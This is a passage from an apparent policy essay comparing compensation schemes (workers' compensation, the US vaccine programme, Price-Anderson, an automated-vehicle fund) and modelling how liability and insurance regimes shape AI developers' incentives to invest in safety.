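The more important objection for AI is the loss of accountability. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose what it knew and pay for the harm it caused, whereas a claim to ACC does neither. Defenders reply that other laws hold companies accountable. New Zealand can prosecute the warehouse company under its Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which provides for fines of up to NZ$3 million for reckless conduct. The Act also forbids companies from insuring against these fines, so they must pay the fines themselves, whereas an insurer usually pays damages. Separately, the evidence is mixed on whether schemes like New Zealand's lead to more accidents.

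The reply is persuasive for the warehouse company, which operates in New Zealand and has a workplace that inspectors can visit. It is much weaker for a developer that sells an agent over the internet from California. New Zealand prosecutors would struggle to reach that developer, and ACC cannot charge it a levy. It may still build a safe agent, but mainly because it sells the same one to Americans and Europeans who can sue. New Zealand is a small market and can rely on other countries' courts to discipline overseas developers. The United States could not do the same if it copied the scheme, because many leading developers are American and US courts are among those where they now risk large damages.

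## Compensation funds paid for by those who create the risk

Some compensation schemes charge the companies that create a risk, unlike New Zealand's, which charges nothing to a Californian developer whose agents injure people in New Zealand. American employers pay for workers' compensation, vaccine makers pay for a federal injury programme, and nuclear operators would share the cost of a major accident. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a fund paid for by the makers of self-driving vehicles. These schemes differ in how much they reduce the charge for safer companies.

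| Scheme | Who pays, and on what basis | Who may claim | What the claimant must prove | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Employers, through premiums that partly follow their own claims | Employees | The injury arose from work | Barred against the employer, allowed against others |
| Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Vaccine makers, through a flat tax on each dose | People injured by a covered vaccine | A listed injury that appeared in time, or causation | Only after a claim to the programme, and then limited |
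| Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear operators, through insurance and an equal charge per reactor | Members of the public harmed by a nuclear accident | The accident caused the harm; after the most severe releases, no need to prove fault | Survive, up to a cap |
| Abraham and Rabin's proposal | Makers of highly automated vehicles, by market share and later by payouts | People physically injured by such a vehicle | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | Barred, with exceptions |

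### Workers' compensation

American states began replacing injured workers' lawsuits with workers' compensation more than a century ago. An employee hurt at work gets medical treatment and part of their lost wages without showing that the employer was careless. In exchange, the employee gives up the right to sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm, and gets nothing for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court upheld New York's version in 1917, reasoning that workers had lost the chance of larger damages but gained moderate compensation "in all cases of injury".

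Only the employer gets this protection. If a machine controlled by an AI agent crushes a warehouse worker's hand, the worker can usually still sue the companies that made the machine and the agent. The employer's insurer can usually reclaim its payments from the damages. The visitor in Case A cannot use the scheme because they are not an employee.

Employers pay through insurance premiums. The simplest way to set them is to charge every roofing company the same rate for each $100 of payroll. But then a roofer that buys safety harnesses pays the same rate as one that doesn't. Insurers therefore adjust the premiums of all but the smallest employers by experience rating. In its basic form, the formula is:

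Premium = Z × the employer's own past losses + (1 − Z) × the industry average

The industry average is the loss an insurer would expect from a typical employer of the same kind and size. Z, which actuaries call credibility, is the weight given to the employer's own record. It ranges from 0 to 1, as Jang's weights for Waymo do. The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

Z, the weight given to an employer's own record, is low for a small employer because that record is mostly luck. A firm with ten employees may go years without an injury and then have one that costs several times its annual premium, and neither is good evidence of how well the firm is run. A firm with a thousand employees has enough injuries every year to show a pattern.

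Suppose Z is 0.1 for a small employer and 0.9 for a large one, and the insurer averages losses over three years. If each employer has one extra $60,000 injury, its average losses rise by $20,000 a year while the injury stays on its record.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average for its size | $10,000 a year | $1,000,000 a year |
| Own losses without the extra injury | None | $1,000,000 a year |
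| Premium without the extra injury | $9,000 a year | $1,000,000 a year |
| Premium with it | $11,000 a year | $1,018,000 a year |
| Extra premium over three years | $6,000 | $54,000 |

In this simplified version, Z is the share of an extra loss that the employer itself eventually pays. The large employer pays 90% of the cost of the injury, so it has nearly the full financial incentive to prevent the next one. The small employer pays 10%, and the rest of the industry pays the other 90%.

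Most states use a more complicated method. *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide by NCCI, which calculates the adjustments for those states, explains that the frequency of injuries counts for more than their cost because the cost of any one accident is largely a matter of chance. When NCCI wrote the guide, most states gave extra weight to the first $18,000 of each loss, so ten injuries costing $5,000 each would raise a premium more than one injury costing $50,000. States also ignore the part of a loss above a limit, which is $250,000 in NCCI's example. This makes sense for falls and strained backs, but it gives employers little reason to worry about a rare disaster, since a $5 million claim would count the same as a $250,000 one.

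The adjustment is also slow. An employer's rating for 2021 generally used its policies from 2017, 2018 and 2019, so an injury in January 2019 would not have affected the premium for two years. And a premium that depends on reported injuries gives employers a reason to hide them, so most states count only 30% of the cost of claims that involve medical treatment but no wage payments.

Experience rating is useful only if the payer can reduce the losses. *Workers Compensation Experience Rating* (1992) quotes the actuary Paul Dorweiler, who thought it suited workers' compensation because employers can fix hazards and enforce safe practices. Economists have found mixed evidence on whether the system reduced workplace deaths.

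### The vaccine programme

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over vaccine injuries drove several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. An injured person files a petition against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, and the manufacturer takes no part in the case.

Vaccine manufacturers fund the programme through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme (HRSA, 2025). The combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella is therefore taxed at $2.25 per dose. Importers also owe the tax, so a foreign manufacturer cannot sell in the United States without contributing.

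A table in the programme's rules lists certain injuries for each vaccine and the period within which they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, for example, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. A person whose injury is not on the table must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. Whether the manufacturer was careless does not matter in either case. The programme pays medical costs, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death.

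Victims have to go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They may then turn down the result and sue, but the law allows few kinds of claim. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 Act bars any claim that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Victims can still sue over a contaminated batch.

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by 1 August 2026. The programme had found 13,310 eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360 and spent about $5.6 billion. The dismissals include 4,342 in the 2011 and 2012 financial years, most of them claims that vaccines had caused autism. Petitioners now succeed much more often. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, of which about 85% ended in compensation. The government had conceded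 only 592 of the 1,452 successful cases and settled most of the others.

Petitions take two to three years on average, far longer than New Zealand's ACC normally has to decide a simple claim. Lawyers are still involved even though petitioners don't have to prove fault, because the two sides argue over causation and the size of the award. According to HRSA, the programme paid about $143 million to petitioners and $64 million in lawyers' fees and costs in the 2025 financial year. Lawyers' fees and costs made up 31% of its spending that year, compared with under 3% in 1991.

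The tax does not reflect how much harm a vaccine does. For petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the programme compensated about three people per million doses of flu vaccine and 0.4 per million doses of rotavirus vaccine, but the tax on both is 75 cents. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led to about 1.2 awards per million doses and carries three times the tax. These rates are only a rough guide to danger, since a settlement does not mean that the vaccine caused the injury. Still, a manufacturer that halved its vaccine's side effects would pay the same tax as before.

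The flat tax is easier to defend for vaccines than it would be for most products. Some side effects are unavoidable, regulators test vaccines closely before licensing them, and many flu vaccine claims are for shoulder injuries caused by a badly placed needle. Congress also wanted manufacturers to stay in the market, and a fixed, predictable charge helped persuade them. A product whose maker could prevent much of the harm would need a different charge. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) nevertheless uses the vaccine programme as the model for a state-backed AI scheme.

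### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit their liability and guarantee money for victims. The Act settles in advance who the defendant is and where the money comes from. It is not a no-fault scheme in the strict sense, because victims still claim against a defendant.

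The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a commercial reactor's owner must assume all liability to the public. If a supplier's faulty valve caused a release, the reactor's owner would still have to pay the victims. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares a severe release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. Victims then don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that the radiation harmed them, which is difficult for a cancer that appears 15 years later. The NRC has never made such a declaration, even for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

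Compensation for a nuclear accident in the US comes in two layers. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, which a 5% surcharge can raise to about $166 million. Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. In 2024 it extended the government's authority to give new reactors this protection, and that authority now runs until the end of 2065.

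If an accident did $5 billion of harm to the public, the plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the other $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay the same $47 million for it as the owner of the best-run reactor in the country, which is less than 1% of the total.

An equal charge could still improve safety by giving every owner a reason to worry about the least safe plant. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support probably mattered at least as much as the shared charge, since an accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry.

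A nuclear plant owner's strongest financial reason to avoid a meltdown may be the risk of losing the reactor. Because of Three Mile Island, the NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites. The average premium for a site's liability cover was about $1.5 million in 2025. Even if a poor safety record doubled that premium, the increase would be small for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year.

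Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares operators the full cost of the worst accidents. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved releases from three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear some $42 billion. Supporters answer that victims are sure of payment and that the Act has cost taxpayers little. No accident has yet used up the first layer. Three Mile Island, the largest source of claims, cost about $71 million, and insurers gave families money for living expenses during the evacuation.

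Both sides have a point, but the Act's record is little evidence of how it would perform in a disaster. Owners could be required to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so they could take more than six years to pay the second layer in full.

Even a flat charge requires a decision about what to count. Under the Act, a plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as one reactor and owe at most $165.9 million, instead of $995.6 million if each reactor counted separately. A levy on each AI model or each running agent would raise a similar question. Cristian Trout has drawn on the nuclear scheme in proposals for AI, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers it as a model for harm that crosses borders.

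### A fund for automated vehicles

"Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", proposed by Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford, takes workers' compensation as its precedent. The manufacturer would pay for every physical injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle, whether or not the vehicle was defective. The proposal covers vehicles that never need a human to take over in the conditions they are designed for. It excludes cars that can ask a driver to intervene, because each crash could lead to an argument about whether the driver responded properly.

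Suppose a driverless car in Ohio hits a cyclist. The cyclist would send a claim to the car owner's insurer, which would pass it to a federal fund for a commission. The fund would pay nearly all medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from a lasting injury. If the cyclist died, the heirs could receive up to $1 million. An administrative judge would resolve disputes, usually on the documents alone.

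The cyclist could not sue the manufacturer, the car's owner or the maker of a faulty component for compensation. The cyclist could still sue for punitive damages where state law allows it, and could bring an ordinary claim against an outsider such as a hacker. The fund would not pay for an injury that the owner caused by neglecting a software update or modifying the car, but it would have to prove the owner's negligence to refuse payment. It could also reject a claim from a cyclist who rode into the back of a car that was stopping properly, since the car's operation would hardly have caused that injury.

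At first, each manufacturer would contribute according to its market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would charge each one according to the number and cost of the claims against its vehicles. If two manufacturers sold equal numbers of cars, and claims cost $20 million for one and $80 million for the other, each would initially pay $50 million. Under the later rule they would pay $20 million and $80 million, and the second would have a strong reason to find out what was wrong with its cars.

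Abraham and Rabin prefer charging the manufacturer to making owners buy the insurance, because an owner has no control over how the car drives. Higher premiums might discourage people from buying a dangerous model, but only if they asked for insurance quotes before choosing a car. The manufacturer would then have to work out how many sales it had lost because of the premiums. Charging it directly is simpler. Because the manufacturer would also pay for crashes that nobody yet knows how to prevent, it would have a reason to research ways of preventing them. A 2019 article from the Cato Institute makes a similar case for charging carmakers, and adds that medical insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers now bear much of the cost of crashes.

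### Objections to the vehicle fund

Abraham and Rabin expect the levy to slow the development of safer cars only slightly, because the potential profits are enormous and a steady levy is easier to plan for than unpredictable verdicts. That is plausible for a company the size of Alphabet, but a start-up might find it harder to pay for crashes that no reasonable engineer could have prevented.

Accidents involving conventional cars are more difficult. If a drunk driver hits an automated car and is injured, it seems wrong for the manufacturer to pay the driver. Abraham and Rabin admit that this argument has considerable weight and suggest excluding egregiously negligent drivers when the automated car played little part in the crash. A sober driver might object to losing the right to sue over a technology they never chose to use. Abraham and Rabin answer that the driver gets compensation in return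 without having to prove a defect, which is a good bargain for most people.

The scheme would be a poor bargain for some of the most seriously injured people. A 30-year-old who earned $150,000 a year and could never work again would exhaust the $1 million wage limit in less than seven years. Abraham and Rabin defend the limit partly because every buyer would pay for the cover through the price of the car, so a higher limit would make people on low incomes subsidise high earners. Buyers could pay extra to raise the limit, up to $10 million.

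The limits also reduce what a manufacturer pays for its worst crashes, but it would pay for many crashes that would never lead to a successful product liability claim. Abraham and Rabin think the overall incentive could be stronger than under present law. For ordinary injuries they are probably right, because it is so costly to prove that software was defective. A clearer weakness is that the fund would not cover property damage. Abraham and Rabin would also abolish manufacturers' liability for it, so owners and their insurers would have to pay. An AI fund on the same terms would not help the company in Case B.

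*Addressing Manufacturers' Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, an article in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, argues that courts should have a chance to apply product liability before a fund replaces it. The proposal allows for that, because the fund would start only when about a quarter of all registered vehicles in the United States were highly automated. In late 2026 the country is far below that level.

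Abraham and Rabin also considered letting manufacturers join earlier if they chose, but worried that a company facing many lawsuits over a bad design might join to save money instead of fixing the design. The same problem could arise in the fund's first years even if membership were compulsory, because contributions would follow market share. A manufacturer with 10% of the market would pay only $5 million if a flaw in its design caused $50 million of injuries, and its competitors would pay the rest. The fund could shorten that period by using the experience-rating formula to give each manufacturer's own record a small weight from the first year and a larger one as data accumulated.

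## When a developer has reason to pay for safety

How much a developer spends on safety depends largely on the share of the harm it causes that it has to pay for. A manufacturer that pays $5 million towards $50 million of injuries, for example, pays for a tenth of the harm. This share differs between lawsuits, insurer-first regimes and levies, and economists have a standard model for comparing these systems.

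### The cost of care and the cost of accidents

Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, credit the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with first arguing that accident law should minimise the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view the law should not try to prevent every accident, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, says more precisely that society should minimise the cost of care plus the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

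A developer has a reason to minimise only the costs that it bears itself. With that change, the developer chooses its level of care, x, to minimise:

c(x) + k × p(x) × L

Here c(x) is the cost of taking care at level x, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level, and L is the victim's loss. The term k is the share of the expected harm that the developer pays for through damages, recovery claims or levies.

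When k is 1, the developer faces the same costs as society and takes the socially efficient amount of care, spending until another pound would prevent less than a pound of harm. When k is 0.25, it stops once another pound would prevent less than £4 of harm, so it leaves out many worthwhile precautions. When k is above 1, it spends too much.

### How much harm returns to the developer

In a lawsuit system, k is the share of victims who sue and either win or settle, multiplied by the average share of their losses that they receive. If 40% of victims win or settle and receive 75% of their losses on average, k is 0.3.

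Under an insurer-first regime where insurers pay for the whole loss, k is the share of their payments that they recover from the developer. If they recover 70p of every pound, k is 0.7. If they paid for only 80% of the loss and victims did not sue for the rest, k would be 0.56.

Under a flat levy, k is zero at the margin, however high the levy is, because one more accident does not change what the developer pays. The American vaccine tax works this way. If a fund instead splits its costs among firms by market share, k equals the developer's market share, which is 0.1 for the manufacturer above. Under an experience-rated levy, k is the weight the fund gives to the developer's own record.

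Suppose, for illustration, that the agent in Case A has a 2% chance each year of injuring a visitor, who would lose £100,000. The expected harm is £2,000 a year. For £600 a year, the developer could add a check that halves the chance of an injury and so reduces the expected harm by £1,000. Society would gain £400 a year from the check, but the developer would save only k × £1,000, so it would add the check only if k is above 0.6.

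| Regime | k | Developer's expected saving | Does it add the £600 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 0.3 | £300 | No |
| Insurer-first, with 70% recovered | 0.7 | £700 | Yes |
| Flat levy | 0 | £0 | No |
| Experience-rated levy | 0.5 | £500 | No |
| Insurer-first, with 20% recovered | 0.2 | £200 | No |

The insurer-first regime gives the best result when insurers recover 70% of what they pay, but a worse result than lawsuits when they recover only 20%. The developer would not spend £600 on the check under lawsuits or under the insurer-first regime with 20% recovery. If the check cost £250, the developer would add it under lawsuits, but still not under the insurer-first regime with 20% recovery. The visitor receives the same prompt payment at either recovery rate.

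An insurer-first regime therefore gives the developer a stronger incentive than lawsuits if:

share of the harm that insurers pay for × share of those payments recovered from the developer > share of victims who sue and win × share of their loss awarded

With the figures above, insurers that pay victims in full must recover more than 30% from the developer. If victims can still sue for whatever insurers do not cover, any money they win from the developer is also added to the left-hand side.

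The threshold of 0.6 assumes that the developer is liable for accidents even when it takes care. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the incentive can be much stronger. If a court would treat the check as reasonable care, adding it removes the developer's whole expected liability of k × £2,000. The developer would then add the check if k were above 0.3. Shavell shows that, for this reason, negligence can produce the right amount of care even when damages are somewhat less than the harm.

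This helps lawsuits and recovery claims equally if both depend on proving negligence. It also requires the developer to know what standard of care a court would apply. Shavell finds that defendants tend to spend too much on care when they are uncertain about that standard.

### Why insurers could strengthen the incentive

In the example, 60% of victims win nothing under the lawsuit system, and the developer pays nothing for their injuries. Under an insurer-first regime, an insurer pays for each of those injuries and would like to recover the money. The insurer also has money, lawyers and experience with similar claims, and few injured visitors have any of these.

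Two papers on medical malpractice apply this reasoning to doctors. Rosenberg and Reinker (2006), in *Improving Medical Malpractice Liability By Allowing Insurers to Take Charge*, argue that high legal costs keep patients from vigorously pursuing most good claims. They propose letting patients hand their claims to health insurers. In *Improve Medical Malpractice Law by Letting Health Care Insurers Take Charge* (2011), they add that doctors' liability insurers would then face other insurers in court, so good claims would succeed more often and fewer weak ones would go ahead.

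Insurers are also better able to take the risk of losing. Suppose a small business has a 60% chance of winning £100,000 and would have to spend £40,000 on the case whatever the result. The claim is worth £20,000 on average, but the owner may not want a 40% chance of losing £40,000. An insurer with hundreds of claims can expect its wins and losses to average out. *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance When Suits Can Be Brought* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2017) shows that insurers will therefore bring cases that their policyholders would have dropped, and can use the proceeds to lower premiums. But if the claim were for only £50,000, bringing it would lose £10,000 on average, and the insurer would normally drop it too.

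Polinsky and Shavell cite a study that put American motor insurers' income from such claims at 27% of what they paid for collisions. That figure doesn't measure k for a developer, because it includes crashes the policyholder caused, where the insurer had nobody to pursue. Insurers therefore recover more than 27% when someone else was to blame. But proving another driver was careless is usually much easier than proving software was defective.

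A victim deciding whether to sue also has no reason to consider how the suit would affect future accidents. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing $1 would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%, but suing would cost the victim $200. No victim sues, so the injurer takes no care and the expected cost is $100. If the injurer knew that victims would sue, it would take the precaution, and the expected cost of the precaution, the loss and the lawsuit would total $4. An insurer that expects many more claims caused by the same developer has a reason to bring a case even if it loses money on it, because it may save on later claims.

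### Why the incentive could weaken

The insurer can raise its premiums instead of suing. Jerry Theodorou, an insurance specialist quoted in R Street Institute's *Selling the Right to Sue*, imagines that some insurers give up their recovery rights when the chance of success is low. He considers selling such claims to hedge funds, which may pursue them more aggressively, a legitimate way to make the responsible party pay. If no one pursues a claim, the insurer and its customers bear the loss. Competition also discourages insurers from suing, because an insurer that pays for a lawsuit that makes an agent safer also reduces its rivals' claims.

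Fewer lawsuits would also mean less public information about what went wrong. Suppose that with lawsuits, k is 0.3 and publicity from each accident costs the developer an average of £40,000 in lost sales. The developer loses £70,000 per accident, so a check that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves it £700 and is worth buying. Now suppose insurers recover 50% of their payments in private settlements, and publicity costs the developer only £5,000. It loses £55,000 per accident and the check saves it only £550, so it no longer buys the check, even though k has risen from 0.3 to 0.5.

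Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that critics have documented insurers encouraging policyholders to hide information to avoid liability. But lawsuits may not make much more information public, because companies often settle them confidentially, as Tesla has done.

An insurer-first regime may also remove punitive damages. Shavell thinks damages above the harm are usually undesirable, but makes an exception for defendants who often escape liability. If only 40% of victims win and each is awarded their full loss, the developer pays 40% of the harm. Multiplying each award by 2.5 would raise that share, k, to 1. An insurer that can recover no more than it paid cannot make up for failed claims in this way.

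A fine could fill the gap, because the developer need not pay the same amount that the victim receives. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, goes further for roads with only self-driving cars and proposes a form of strict liability in which the damages go to the state. In his model, making manufacturers strictly liable to victims would tend to leave accident risks the same as if there were no liability.

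Raising k also costs money. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover, so strict liability for AI would make people pay twice to insure the same injury, the second time through higher prices. In the example, the check is worth £400 a year to society, so a regime that persuades the developer to add it is not worthwhile if it costs an extra £500 a year in insurance and legal expenses. Geistfeld's objection also applies to insurer-first regimes, although they avoid some legal costs if insurers settle most claims among themselves. Lawsuits are an expensive alternative. Shavell reports estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

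Whether an insurer-first regime raises or lowers k probably depends on the size of the loss. Few people will sue an AI developer over a £5,000 injury, so k under lawsuits is close to zero, and insurers that combine many small claims could easily raise it. A person with a severe brain injury can find a good lawyer and may win a very large award. For injuries like that, an insurer-first regime could reduce k unless, like Britain's, it leaves the victim free to sue the developer directly.

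### Premiums that steer buyers

Even if insurers recover nothing, the developer may have a reason to add the check, because its customers pay the premiums. Suppose two agents are identical except that one has the check and costs £600 more a year. The insurer expects to pay £1,000 a year for injuries caused by the safer agent and £2,000 for the other. If the insurer charges those amounts as premiums, the safer agent costs customers £400 less overall, and they have a good reason to choose it. If the insurer charges everyone £1,500, the safer agent costs them £600 more.

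Calabresi called the second situation an "externality due to insufficient subcategorization", meaning that the insurer charges the same price for different risks. Hanson and Logue argue that this is normal for insurance against injuries from products. A customer who pays the same premium whatever they buy has no financial reason to choose the safer product.

They give two reasons why insurers spend too little on finding out which products are safer. First, an insurer's advantage from this research soon disappears. If it discovers that one lawnmower is more dangerous than another and prices accordingly, the manufacturer has a reason to improve the dangerous one, which benefits every insurer. Second, the insurer has to share the savings with its customers. If $25 goggles would cut a customer's expected injury costs by $50, the insurer must offer a discount of more than $25 to persuade the customer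 to buy them.

Hanson and Logue accept that motor insurance may be an exception, because it separates risks reasonably well. Insurers can also steer buyers by refusing cover. Rosenberg and Adediran argue in *Strengthening the Power of Health Care Insurers to Regulate Medical Device Risks* that health insurers' decisions about what to cover and buy determine whether a device succeeds commercially. An insurer could have a similar effect by refusing to cover agents without the check, provided it could tell which agents had one.

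### Contracts between developers and deployers

The law may make the developer pay first, but a contract can pass the cost to the deployer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. Both sides can spend money on safety, and they bargain over the price of access. If a regulator moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer charges more for access, and neither safety spending nor anyone's profit changes. New liability can increase safety spending, but only if the extra costs are mostly ones that better safety would reduce.

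Tsoy's model seriously challenges the idea that k for the developer is what matters, because in the model the total liability of the developer and its customers matters more than how the law divides it. But this result depends on customers bearing the losses that their contracts pass to them. A deployer that pays the same insurance premium whichever agent it uses gains nothing from the check, so it has no reason to pay the developer for it. With uniform premiums, the insurer's ability to recover from the developer would therefore matter again.

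The developer may also underinvest because it shares the benefits with its customers. If a £600 check saves a deployer £1,000 and bargaining gives the developer half, the developer receives only £500, so it does not pay for the check. With software, though, one improvement can protect every customer. If the same check served ten such deployers, the developer would receive £5,000. Tsoy finds that the developer's return on safety spending grows with the number of businesses it supplies.

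Contracts could also make an insurer give back the money it recovers from a developer. Suppose the deployer has promised to reimburse the developer for any claim over its use of the agent. The deployer's insurer pays the visitor £100,000 and recovers it from the developer, which then demands £100,000 from the deployer. If the deployer's policy covers that promise, the same insurer pays again.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with no exposure to a loss is likely to spend too little on preventing it. Dividing the loss does not fully solve this. If the developer and the deployer each pay half, both have a k of 0.5, and neither would spend £600 on a check that saves £1,000, because it would save only £500 itself. Shavell shows that strict liability cannot give both of them the full incentive if they act independently and their shares add up to the loss.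 A negligence rule can, because a careless party may have to pay the whole loss if the other took reasonable care.

### Developers that cannot pay

A developer with £50,000 in assets cannot cover a £100,000 loss. Even if the law made it responsible for the entire loss, the check would reduce its chance of losing £50,000 from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth £500 to the developer, less than the check costs. A successful lawsuit or recovery claim doesn't change this, because either would be paid from the same £50,000.

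Compulsory liability insurance can help if the insurer knows whether the developer has added the check and sets the premium accordingly. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance makes matters worse if the insurer cannot tell, because the developer no longer risks even its own £50,000.

A levy based on expected harm is better suited to a small developer. A fund could charge £2,000 a year for an agent without the check and £1,000 for one with it. The developer can afford either, and the difference gives it the full incentive to add the check before anybody is hurt. However, the fund has to estimate the risk in advance, whereas a court only has to measure the harm after an accident. An experience-rated levy, by contrast, changes only after accidents have happened.

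Very large developers have the same problem with catastrophes. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict but capped liability for the developers of the most advanced models. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would probably lead them to do less, without making them more careful in what they still do. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also lists competition for market share and the hope of a government bailout among the reasons companies take too little care.

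### How much work agents do

The model holds the number of agents fixed, but total harm also depends on how much people use them. Suppose one more customer would gain £1,300 a year from an agent, before safety costs. Even with the check, the agent causes £1,000 a year in expected harm. The check adds £600, bringing the total cost to £1,600, so society loses £300 if the customer uses the agent.

A negligence rule does not prevent this, because the developer has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining accidents. It can sell the agent profitably for anything above £600. Under strict liability it would have to charge at least £1,600, and the customer would decline. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) introduced this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do.

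Insurer-first regimes have an advantage here even without recovery, because the customer must pay a premium of about £1,000 to cover the remaining injuries, which makes the agent not worth using. A flat levy of £1,000 per customer would also deter use, though it would give developers no reason to add the check. If the developer is overseas and pays no levy, New Zealand's scheme would neither deter use nor give the developer a reason to add the check.

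### Reputation and regulation

A developer may add the check without any legal reason if customers will pay for it. *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to distinguish themselves from competitors. According to Shavell, liability is unnecessary when the people at risk are the customers and they know exactly how dangerous each product is. If they know only the average risk, a company cannot charge more for a product that is safer than its rivals', so without liability it has no reason to make one. The visitor in Case A is not a customer, though the warehouse company might still pay for a safer agent to protect its own staff or its reputation. It has less reason to do so if its insurer pays for the visitor's injury without raising the premium.

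If a regulator requires the check and enforces the rule, k no longer matters for that precaution. But to choose the right rule, the regulator has to know that the check exists, what it costs and how well it works, and the developer usually knows more about all three. Shavell therefore favours liability or taxes where the state has poor information about precautions, and regulation where companies could not pay for the harm or victims would struggle to discover who caused it. AI agents present problems for both approaches. Rules can require the precautions that regulators already understand, but developers will look for new ones only if they expect to pay for much of the harm those precautions would prevent.

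## What past schemes did to accident rates

If people take less care when they pay for less of the harm they cause, accidents should have become more common wherever lawmakers replaced lawsuits with insurance. Economists have looked for that increase mainly among drivers. Police record nearly every road death, and researchers can compare the sixteen American states that adopted no-fault motor insurance in the early and mid-1970s with the states that kept ordinary lawsuits. There is less evidence about companies, although an AI developer is more like an employer or a manufacturer than a driver.

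### American drivers

American no-fault laws allow lawsuits only above a threshold, which may be set by medical bills or by the seriousness of the injury. In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes published an influential estimate of these laws' effect on road safety, using fatal accident rates in all fifty states from 1967 to 1976. According to the Cato Institute's *The Faults of No-Fault*, she found that a $500 threshold was associated with about 4% more fatal accidents and a $1,500 threshold with more than 10%, while the weakest laws had no clear effect. She estimated a total of between 376 and 1,009 extra fatal accidents in the states that adopted no-fault.

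An effect that grows with the strictness of the law is more convincing than a single average, because any rival explanation has to fit the same pattern. But Landes's study was soon criticised. *A Reply to Landes* (Levmore and O'Connell, 1983) called it "faulty", though O'Connell was hardly neutral, since he had co-written the 1965 study that made the case for no-fault. Zador and Lund, of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, made more specific criticisms in *Re-Analysis of the Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Fatal Crashes* (1986). Landes had left out changes in drinking ages, helmet laws, speed limits and the size of cars, any of which could alter the number of deaths by a few per cent. When they re-ran the analysis, the increase she had found disappeared. Later accounts differ on whether they found no significant effect or a fall in deaths.

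A US Department of Transportation study, *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo, 1984), used a simpler method. It compared each no-fault state's fatal accident rate per mile in the four years before no-fault with the rate in the four years after, and did the same for the 34 states that kept lawsuits. The average change was almost identical in the two groups, and Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect. However, the test could detect only a difference of about 7% or more, so it would probably have missed the 4% that Landes attributed to a $500 threshold. Results also varied among the no-fault states, with the fatal accident rate falling much further in Georgia than in the lawsuit states, and much less in Massachusetts.

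A second round of studies had decades more data. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, used data from all the states from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states had chosen no-fault because of their accident records. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes an earlier version covering 1982 to 1994. Before adjustment, the fatality rate was about 15% lower in the no-fault states. But the lawsuit states had more speeding, more drinking, more driving on dangerous rural roads and poorer emergency care. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that no-fault raised the fatality rate by 5.5% to 9.9%.

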